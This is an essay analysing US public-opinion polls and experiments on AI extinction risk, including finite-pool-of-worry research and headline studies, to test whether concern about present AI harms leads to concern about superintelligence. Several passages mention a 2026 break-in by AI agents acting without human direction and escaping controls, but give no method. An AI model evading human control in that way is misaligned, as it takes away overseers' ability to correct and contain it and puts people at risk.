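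The Politico result looks different depending on which levels of risk a writer counts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is an accurate headline if it includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk "moderate". Another 20% saw a significant risk. An editor could just as accurately have written that only 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

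Questions about policy have the same problem. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used fairly neutral wording to ask the public about a pause on AI research and estimated support at 51%, while YouGov's versions of the question found 58% to 61%. In September 2026 Politico's respondents favoured a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options that month, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. But another 47% wanted companies to slow down, and some of them would surely have supported a pause if the only alternative had been to carry on.

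*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, like that for medicines, rather than industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, so some caution is sensible. However, Quinnipiac, which does not campaign for them, found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slow development. Neither figure shows why people want the rules, since a parent who fears only companion chatbots could support both.

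### Agreeing that extinction matters and ranking it first

In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both results. The wording was identical, so it can't explain the gap of about 30 points. The students differed from the voters in age, education and probably familiarity with AI, and they answered a year later, but two polls can't show which of these differences mattered.

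Respondents can agree with the statement without choosing between priorities. Someone who calls AI extinction a global priority can say the same about malaria, soil erosion and many other problems. The statement also mentions nuclear war and pandemics, which people already take seriously, though not equally. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war while 26% chose a pandemic. Some of the 70% may have agreed mostly because the statement listed AI alongside nuclear war.

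A ranking question makes people choose between issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026, that asked the same people both a ranking question and a question about extinction. It found that 27% thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, 6% put AI among their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, about 2% gave both answers, 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, and 69% did neither.

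| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not say it was likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

In a survey of 3,008 voters, more than a quarter expected AI to wipe out humanity, but 94% were more worried about other things.

By the table's figures, about 7% of voters who think extinction likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could shrink that gap to nothing or roughly double it. Either way, voters in this poll who thought AI would probably kill everyone were barely more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Persuading people that extinction is likely might therefore change very few votes.

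"Don't care" in Jain's title overstates what the poll shows. A voter limited to two choices may have picked prices and health care but would have put AI third. She may expect extinction in 300 years, or think no politician could prevent it. People who believe extinction is both near and preventable would presumably rank AI higher, but that is a guess, because the poll didn't separate them out.

### The claim that concern has halved

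Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady, with around 60% of people in various polls saying they are concerned. But in 2026, a claim circulated among people interested in AI safety that Seismic had found a drop in this concern from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, warnings about superintelligence might be putting people off.

The halving is doubtful. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so it could only have found a two-year fall by comparing its result with an earlier poll. If that poll worded its question differently, the wording alone could explain the apparent fall. Trippenbach and colleagues, who had Seismic's data, don't mention a fall, but they do say that some other polls suggested a decline in concern about AI harms. The claim may have come from those polls.

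Other polls show how easily someone could produce such a drop by accident, by comparing answers to different questions. The 36% matches YouGov's late-2024 figure for concern about the end of the human race. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos asked more than 4,400 adults about AI having uncontrollable consequences, and 67% agreed, according to Futurism. The higher figure came nine months later, so these polls can't be the pair behind the claim unless somebody muddled the dates, and the matching numbers may be a coincidence. Still, the two polls show that responses about "uncontrollable consequences" and "the end of the human race" can differ by 31 points even if nobody's opinion changes.

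YouGov's series also makes it unlikely that concern halved. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern in 2023 at 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives, so the national figure that year was far below 67% unless moderates were much more worried than either group. Concern on this measure may have dipped by late 2024, and YouGov (2025) then reported that it had risen since March 2025. Neither "steady" nor "halved" describes that pattern well. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-running polls with comparable questions about AI are rare, so people looking for a trend often combine two unrelated surveys.

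### After the break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should be a good test of whether a present failure can make people take superintelligence more seriously. By September the subject was widely discussed, and pollsters were running many polls.

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most respondents in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 people on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing.

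Whether people had become *more* worried is harder to say. It takes the same question before and after, and the questions that pollsters repeated were mostly about AI in general:

- Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, and in late September 53% did.
- Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March.
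- Researchers at Rutgers University asked about emotions. Half of their respondents were worried about AI in July 2026, and 30% were angry, up from 19% in late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

The Quinnipiac figure did not move. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the 55% in March was already 11 points higher than the previous April. So Americans soured on AI before the break-in rather than because of it. Sampling error alone could produce the three-point Reuters/Ipsos rise between two polls of about 1,300 people. That comparison would also miss any immediate reaction, because August came after the July break-in. The Rutgers interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before the news and some after, and the earlier reading was almost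 two years old.

YouGov has the best repeated question on extinction. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44%, about the same as in 2023. The increase among liberals took place over three years, and concern was already rising in 2025, but some of the increase may well have followed the break-in. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats calling AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans.

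Even a clear jump in concern in September would be hard to attribute to the break-in. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. These were direct warnings about catastrophe, so people who favour such warnings could also cite any rise in concern as evidence for their approach.

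People also still seem to see human misuse as the main danger of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll taken two months after a break-in by AI agents that no human had directed, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A third is still a large share for a threat that until recently was found only in films.

### Whether the same people hold both worries

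The gateway claim would be more plausible if people who worry about present harms also tended to worry about extinction. CBS News found that people who expected AI to eliminate jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This is a correlation between general attitudes to AI, so it is only weak evidence about concern over extinction specifically.

Such a correlation could also easily arise even if concern about present harms doesn't carry over to superintelligence. Distrust is a plausible common cause of both concerns, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as part of a wider system that is failing them, and someone with that grievance might expect the worst from AI on every question.

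In an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 400 distrust technology companies. Among the distrustful, 80% worry about jobs and 60% fear extinction. Among the other 600, the figures are 40% and 20%. Within each group, the two worries are unrelated. Overall, 560 people worry about jobs (320 distrustful and 240 others), and 240 of those (192 and 48), or 43%, fear extinction. Of the 440 who don't worry about jobs, 120, or 27%, fear extinction. A pollster would see this 16-point gap because distrustful people are more likely to have each worry, but a campaigner might conclude that worry about jobs leads to worry about extinction. In this example, reassuring all 560 people about their jobs would not change how many of them fear extinction.

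Concern about superintelligence could also lead people to worry more about present harms. A student who reads about superintelligence and comes to expect machines to outperform people at everything has a new reason to worry about her career. Some of the correlation may come from how people fill in surveys, because a respondent who clicks "somewhat concerned" all the way down a long list will look worried about everything on it.

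Changes over time offer a slightly better test, and one of them goes against the gateway claim. In 2025, YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen. If worry about jobs had been driving worry about extinction, the two should have moved together. The test is still weak, because national averages can hide people moving in opposite directions, and worry about some other harm could have raised concern about extinction. A pollster who interviewed the same parents before and after the coverage of Adam Raine's death could at least have seen which worry changed first.

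## Whether worry about one danger raises or lowers worry about another

Several research teams interviewed people before and after the arrival of COVID-19 to see whether they still worried about climate change. The results are relevant to the gateway claim because psychologists had competing theories about how a new worry affects an old one.

### Three hypotheses

According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If she is right, a parent who starts worrying about chatbots will worry less about other threats, including superintelligence.

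According to the *finite pool of attention* hypothesis, people's attention is limited, rather than their capacity for worry. The parent might read and talk less about superintelligence because she is busy reading about chatbots, but still be just as worried about it when a pollster asks.

*Affect generalisation* is the idea that worry spreads from one threat to others. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, write that worry about one risk can make a person more worried about all other threats, citing a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, limit the effect to related threats. If worry spreads to all threats, a campaigner trying to raise concern about superintelligence could start from almost any danger, but if it spreads only to related ones, chatbots are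 probably a better starting point than pandemics.

| Hypothesis | When worry about one danger rises, attention to another | When worry about one danger rises, worry about another |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | No firm prediction | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls, if attention follows the new worry | No firm prediction |
| Affect generalisation | No firm prediction | Rises |

Affect generalisation and a finite pool of attention could both be true, because people can worry more about something they read less about.

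Before 2020 the evidence for a finite pool of worry was suggestive but thin. Ekinci and Van Lange describe a 2004 experiment with 14 participants, in which farmers who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate and less about other risks than farmers who saw past climate data. They also mention that the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, during the financial crisis, though politicians were changing what they said about climate at the same time. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, cite research showing that after Japan's 2011 earthquake, more public anxiety about nuclear accidents went with less anxiety about global warming and chemical food additives.

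### Climate worry during the pandemic

Researchers treated COVID-19 as a natural experiment. It made whole countries afraid for months, which no experimenter could do, and it arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's existing views on climate change. If worry about climate change fell as worry about the virus rose, the virus would be a plausible cause. The weakness is that no country escaped the pandemic to serve as a comparison, and lockdowns changed people's work, income and news as well as their worries.

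Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, ran the broadest test, in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, the psychologist behind the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

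*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, used about 15,000 survey responses gathered in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, and a survey of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020. It also analysed 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Its summary made a bolder claim than the later version did, that "worry begets worry".

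The effects in the six cities were mostly small. The supplementary tables to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, the study's preprint, show that as daily cases rose, people worried very slightly more about climate change and thought about it very slightly less. Worry about the economy rose about six times as steeply, which is unsurprising because the pandemic was putting people out of work. Worry about terrorism did not measurably change, although the 2020 version had reported that it rose.

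The link was much stronger in the American survey. Each extra point of worry about COVID-19 was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change, after controlling for party, ideology, age and education. The figure was 0.17 points for the economy, 0.07 for immigration and roughly zero for illegal immigration. Respondents who give the same answer to every question can't explain the whole pattern, because they would have raised the figure for illegal immigration too. Trust in scientists may be a cause of both worries, since Americans who believed epidemiologists about the virus in April 2020 probably also believed climatologists about warming.

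In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of the same people in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change was stayed the same on three of four measures. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", they fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans, but these changes were so small that they were detectable only because the sample was large.

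When the same respondents compared the two threats directly, 43% said COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future of the UK and 42% said climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. They also found no correlation between hearing about Australian wildfires, melting glaciers or Extinction Rebellion protests and changes in how severe people thought climate change was. If a pandemic does not change settled beliefs, campaigns may not either. One limitation is that the survey measured beliefs about seriousness rather than worry, and people can still believe a problem is serious long after they have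 stopped worrying about it.

Gregersen and colleagues asked 7,998 Norwegians the same question about their worry over climate change in January 2020 and January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, among everyone who answered in each year, including people who answered only once. This looks at first like support for the finite pool of worry.

But in a subsample of 2,065 people, worry about infection had no significant correlation with the change in climate worry. If worry about the virus had reduced worry about the climate, the people most worried about infection should have shown the largest fall. Respondents born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall, although they were about as worried about the virus as most older people. Something other than worry about the virus may have reduced climate worry in Norway that year.

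One weakness of the Norwegian study, which Gregersen and colleagues acknowledge, is that respondents were not very worried about catching the virus, perhaps because Norway had few cases or because months of news had numbed them. Such a small new worry might not reduce other worries much, even if the pool of worry is finite. The researchers also asked about infection only in January 2021, so they couldn't see whether people whose fear of the virus had grown most became less worried about climate.

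In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Stefkovics and colleagues used nationally representative surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight further rise during the pandemic. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about climate change. They write that fear of the virus "reinforces" climate concern, but the association doesn't support a claim that strong, because some people may worry more than others about everything.

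Research on AI shows some sign of such a general tendency. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted a national sample of US adults into four groups by how they worried about AI. Which group people belonged to was associated with how they saw driving safety in their own community. Fear of AI probably doesn't make local drivers seem more dangerous, and the paper attributes the link to a sensitivity to risk that underlies both concerns.

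### Evidence that points the other way

In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) studied tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that they supported the finite pool of worry. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger. However, if the most frightened users switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound less frightened even if everyone was as worried about climate change as before.

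The relationship may also depend on what people fear about the first danger. In an online survey of 434 US adults in February 2021, people who thought COVID-19 was a severe disease were more concerned about climate change, while people who thought they were likely to catch it were less concerned. One possible explanation is that people who think about severity are considering how badly things can go for everyone, while people who expect to fall ill are occupied with an urgent problem of their own. The survey measured people only once, so it can't establish cause.

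If the pattern held for AI, it would be awkward for campaigners, because Trippenbach and colleagues advise starting with dangers that people can relate to their own lives. A mother who thinks chatbots can seriously harm children might become more open to warnings about superintelligence, but she might have no patience for them if she thinks her own son is in immediate danger.

Attention and worry may also be more closely linked than the surveys suggest. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), said his team had found that directing attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, can make it seem more frightening. If so, a danger that stays out of the news long enough might come to seem less serious, and surveys a year or so apart could miss such a slow decline.

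### Worries as competing species

Marasco and colleagues took an ecological model of how species eat, compete with or help each other and applied it to worries about the environment, the economy, safety, immigration and social issues. Their data came from surveys that Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, carried out in 31 countries between 2012 and 2019. In the model, one worry can reduce a second while the second increases the first, just as foxes reduce the number of rabbits while rabbits increase the number of foxes.

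For a single country, the equation is

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = g_i P_i (1 - P_i) - \sum_{h \neq i} g_h P_h P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of all answers that name worry $i$, and $g_i$ is how fast that worry's pull on respondents is growing. The first term is the worry's own growth, which slows as its share rises. The second is the share it loses as each other worry $h$ grows, and the loss is larger when both worries are common. If the pull of worry $h$ is shrinking, $g_h$ is negative and worry $i$ gains share.

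Suppose the economy gets 50% of the answers and the environment 10%. Suppose also that the economy's pull grows at a rate of 0.2 a year and no other worry's pull changes. The environment's share then falls at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point, a year.

Marasco and colleagues report that worry about the economy reduced worry about the environment 60.6% of the time, while worry about the environment increased worry about the economy 61.7% of the time. They propose a "pyramid of worries", with the economy at the bottom, where it displaces other worries, and the environment at the top, where other worries displace it. Superintelligence would presumably be even higher than the environment, and so easier to displace.

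One reason to doubt this is that Eurobarometer asked people for the two most important issues they personally faced, so its data measure salience and are weak evidence of how much people worry. In the worked example, the environment's share of the answers fell even though its own pull never changed.

The second reason is that the paper labels worry A as raising or lowering worry B almost entirely from the sign of B's own growth rate, measured against people who answered "other", "none" or "don't know". This seems inconsistent with the equation, in which A takes share from B when A's growth rate is positive. The labeling also explains why the paper reports the same figure, 60.6%, for the effect of the economy on the environment and the effect of all the other worries on the environment. A figure that depends only on whether worry about the environment was growing can't show that worry about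 the economy affected it. The asymmetry Marasco and colleagues describe may be real, but these percentages are poor evidence for it.

### Experiments that create the worry

In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange randomly assigned 402 people in the UK to read a short text about either the threat of COVID-19 or the history of doors, so that differences in people's general tendency to worry would not skew the comparison. The COVID-19 text made people more anxious but had no effect on their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second study found no effect on behaviour or intentions towards refugees.

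This experiment's design is close to the one needed to test the gateway claim, and its result fits neither the finite pool of worry nor affect generalisation. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. But reading one more text about COVID-19 after a year of the pandemic is a weak treatment, and the main outcomes measured something closer to mobilisation than to concern. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt psychologically closer to the pandemic were more willing to help with the other crises, but Ekinci and Van Lange did not assign that closeness at random.

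In a set of studies in the United States and Canada, researchers tested a comparison closer to the one in the Center for AI Safety's statement. They found no evidence that the pandemic crowded out public concern about climate change, and some evidence that comparing climate change to COVID-19 may increase that concern. This is encouraging for campaigners who compare AI with pandemics. But respondents already knew about climate change, most of them probably for decades, so the analogy only had to make it feel more urgent.

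### What this means for superintelligence

The COVID-19 studies are good evidence that people can keep an existing worry when they gain a new one. This counts against a simple version of the displacement claim, that people who start worrying about chatbots must stop worrying about superintelligence. It counts equally against any version of the distraction claim that assumes people have a limited capacity for worry.

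The gateway claim requires worry about one danger to make people believe in another that they had found unfamiliar or far-fetched, and these studies did not test that. By 2019, climate change had been measured for decades, and many people already accepted it as one of the world's problems. The other threats in Sisco and colleagues' tables, such as terrorism, unemployment and immigration, were familiar too. A better comparison would be a danger that few people had thought about before 2020, such as a solar storm that destroys power grids. If people who became frightened of COVID-19 had also started to take solar storms seriously, that would be much closer to the effect the gateway claim predicts for superintelligence.

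COVID-19 was also a far larger shock than any campaign could produce. It closed schools and killed millions of people, yet its measured effect on worry about climate change in the six cities was close to zero. An advertisement about chatbots would need to have a larger effect with a much weaker stimulus. However, chatbots and superintelligence are more closely related, since both are AI and often products of the same companies. Someone who comes to distrust OpenAI over a teenager's death has a reason to doubt its plans for more powerful systems, whereas a virus gives people no reason to change their minds about carbon dioxide. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are a closer test in this respect because they dealt only with AI.

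Some writers have applied the finite pool of worry to superintelligence as though it were established. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that films about Skynet have given superintelligence a charisma that climate change lacks, so people risk worrying too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change. They cite Weber for the claim that worry is limited, but the sentence they quote from her is about how much *attention* people have. The pandemic studies support a limit on attention much better than a limit on worry. Agar and Vilaça also say that humanity's total pool is large and that people can divide the worrying among themselves, which makes competition between worries less severe even if each person's pool is small.

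Some people are also already familiar with the idea of superintelligence. The voters in Jain's poll who already thought extinction from AI was likely are more like the people who worried about climate change in 2019 than like people who have never thought about superintelligence. If they react as people did in the pandemic, then after a year of news about chatbots and children they would be about as worried about extinction as before, but would spend less time reading and talking about it.

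## The headline experiments on AI risk

COVID-19 and climate change have little in common, so worries about different AI risks may not affect each other as those two worries did. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran experiments that dealt only with AI. Their paper, published in PNAS in April 2025, is the best experimental evidence on the distraction claim. Campaigners also cite it when they discuss starting from present harms, though it was not designed to test that approach.

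### How the experiments worked

The three experiments had 10,800 participants, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 went out to 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, Study 2 to 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and Study 3 to 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part more than once, and the researchers balanced each sample by ideology and gender.

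Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers.

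Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Three of the ratings matter most here:

- *capability*, or how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem
- *likelihood*, or how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- *impact*, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The capability question is muddled because someone can think AI is capable of something it will probably never do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and replaced the question in Study 2 with separate questions about likelihood and impact. Study 3 used all three questions.

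None of the three questions measures whether people are worried. The paper often describes the answers as "concern", but a respondent could be sure that AI will produce biased decisions without worrying about it. The ten-year limit also matters for existential risk, because someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone in 2045 should rate extinction within ten years as unlikely.

### What the headlines changed

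Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. If the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore reported beside each ordinary p-value one adjusted for the number of tests, which makes the threshold harder to pass. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with seeing no headlines.

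| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
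| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step, say from 3 to 4, while the rest stay where they were. On the ten-point scale, the change was smaller relative to the length of the scale and was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

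All the effects on perceived existential risk reported in the article's text come from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi had doubts about. The text includes no estimate of whether the headlines made extinction within ten years seem more likely. So the claim that existential headlines "increase concerns for catastrophic risks" is probably right, but it is based on the weakest of the three measures.

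Seven of the ten rows concern present harms, and the distraction claim predicts that these will be negative. Six are positive, but only one of them, from Study 1, remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The exception is the 0.42 fall in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2. This is larger than the 0.31 rise in existential capability on a scale of the same length, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 did not replicate the fall, but the two studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen present harm rather than all of them.

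Judging from the reported p-values, Study 3's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points in people's concern about bias or lost jobs. A rough average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. That is compatible with no effect or a small distraction effect, but not with existential headlines eliminating this concern.

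### How people rated the risks overall

In Study 3, people rated present harms well above existential risks on both capability and likelihood, and also rated AI's benefits above existential risks on both. These differences were much more noticeable than any effect of the headlines. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried about present risks".

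People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. They more likely gave a high number to anything they considered significant than thought a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as biased software. If so, a ten-point scale has no room for the difference between thousands of unfair decisions and billions of deaths, and the ratings can't show whether someone has grasped how large the loss would be, which is a big part of taking superintelligence seriously.

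### Limits of the evidence

The control group read nothing, so the comparison mixes the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading about AI at all. A control group that read five mundane stories about AI would have separated the two. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in and adjusted their answers.

Each participant read the headlines once and answered in the same survey, so we don't know whether the effects lasted even a few days. Real news coverage goes on for months, and other people argue about it. Repeated coverage could have larger effects, or people could get used to it.

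Hoes and Gilardi offered participants a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the three ratings and gives no estimate of whether the headlines changed what people did.

The experiments also can't show how existential warnings affect newsrooms or legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the findings weigh against the idea that these warnings distract individuals from present dangers, but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Arvind Narayanan has given up the distraction argument for both individuals and institutions, though he changed his mind before the paper appeared.

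Finally, the fieldwork ended more than a year before the press covered Adam Raine's death and two years before the Hugging Face break-in. A headline about AI escaping human control, which described a prediction in June 2024, might now remind people of something that has happened, and could easily have a different effect.

### The comparison the gateway claim needs

Testing whether concern about present dangers leads people to take superintelligence risk seriously requires comparing the existential-risk ratings of people who read about present harms with those of people who read nothing.

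Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to test whether reading about AI's present harms changes how people rate its existential risks. The paper's figure plots existential risk ratings for all four groups in Study 3, including the group that read about present harms. But the text gives no estimate or significance test for that group, and the discussion does not address the question. The data and code are in Harvard Dataverse, a research archive, so the comparison would need a new analysis rather than a new experiment. No published replication or later experiment appears to report the result.

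In Study 1, existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. The evidence for this carry-over was weaker in Study 3. If worry simply spreads between related threats, the effect should work equally well in the other direction, with present-harm headlines raising existential ratings.

But the headlines may have worked by making AI seem powerful. A machine that could overthrow humanity could presumably also write convincing misinformation, so readers who believe the first have reason to believe the second. The reverse inference is much weaker. A story about a hiring program that rejects qualified women makes AI look unfair and rather stupid, which might make it harder for readers to imagine AI taking over the world.

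Even a clear result from the existing data would apply to only part of the strategy. The present-harm headlines dealt with threats such as discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich. Soares and other campaigners now talk about chatbots and suicide, which might affect people quite differently.

In *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a technology entrepreneur openly presents the gateway claim as a bet that "an engaged public is a teachable one", and that a parent who first notices AI companions may come to understand why developers can't make such systems reliably safe. The essay cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as good news. The result suggests that campaigners can discuss extinction without making people care less about children or jobs, but it doesn't show whether noticing AI companions would lead the parent to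 understand the wider safety problem.

### Later studies that come close

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether predictions about advanced AI affect a more familiar worry, losing one's job. Their survey experiment on 2,440 US adults, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), used forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs. They did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen, or how much they supported retraining or a universal basic income.

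Here too, a forecast about advanced AI affected a nearer worry, and the effect was again small. The result also shows that a message can raise anxiety while barely changing policy views.

Kestin and Soares studied the effect of a direct argument by surveying people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about Soares's book. They matched the answers of 89 attendees. After the event, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. However, the attendees had chosen to come, so many of them may already have been worried. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares had co-written the book. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same argument would affect people who had never taken the idea seriously.

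Two message tests have compared present harms with extinction more directly, but they measured mobilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which themes had the most potential to mobilise 1,063 people. Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran a larger randomised trial. Its Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, lists the outcomes as behavioural intentions and actions such as signing a petition. These outcomes don't show whether reading about a present harm such as surveillance changed how worried participants were about superintelligence.

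Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of the whole sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of "dial tests", in which people register their reactions while listening to a message. The research firm tested conservative and liberal men and women in late July and August 2026. Largely in line with the gateway claim, it expected that a message should start with people's current concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation.

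In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the message could win support for regulation without concern about present dangers leading to concern about catastrophic ones.

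For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that catastrophic risks, which had seemed like conjecture in July, now seemed plausible.

Both rounds covered worries about jobs and children, but the first still left conservatives unconvinced. An example of AI agents escaping controls seems to have helped, and it is direct evidence for part of the argument about superintelligence. This is encouraging for campaigners who use present failures as evidence, but less so for those who hope that worry about jobs or children will by itself lead people to worry about superintelligence.

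The focus groups can't establish that, though. The firm reports no control group, and it changed other things between the rounds. For the second script, it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Every group that heard about Hugging Face had also heard about present harms first, so the break-in might have been just as persuasive if the script had opened with it.

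### An experiment that would test the claim

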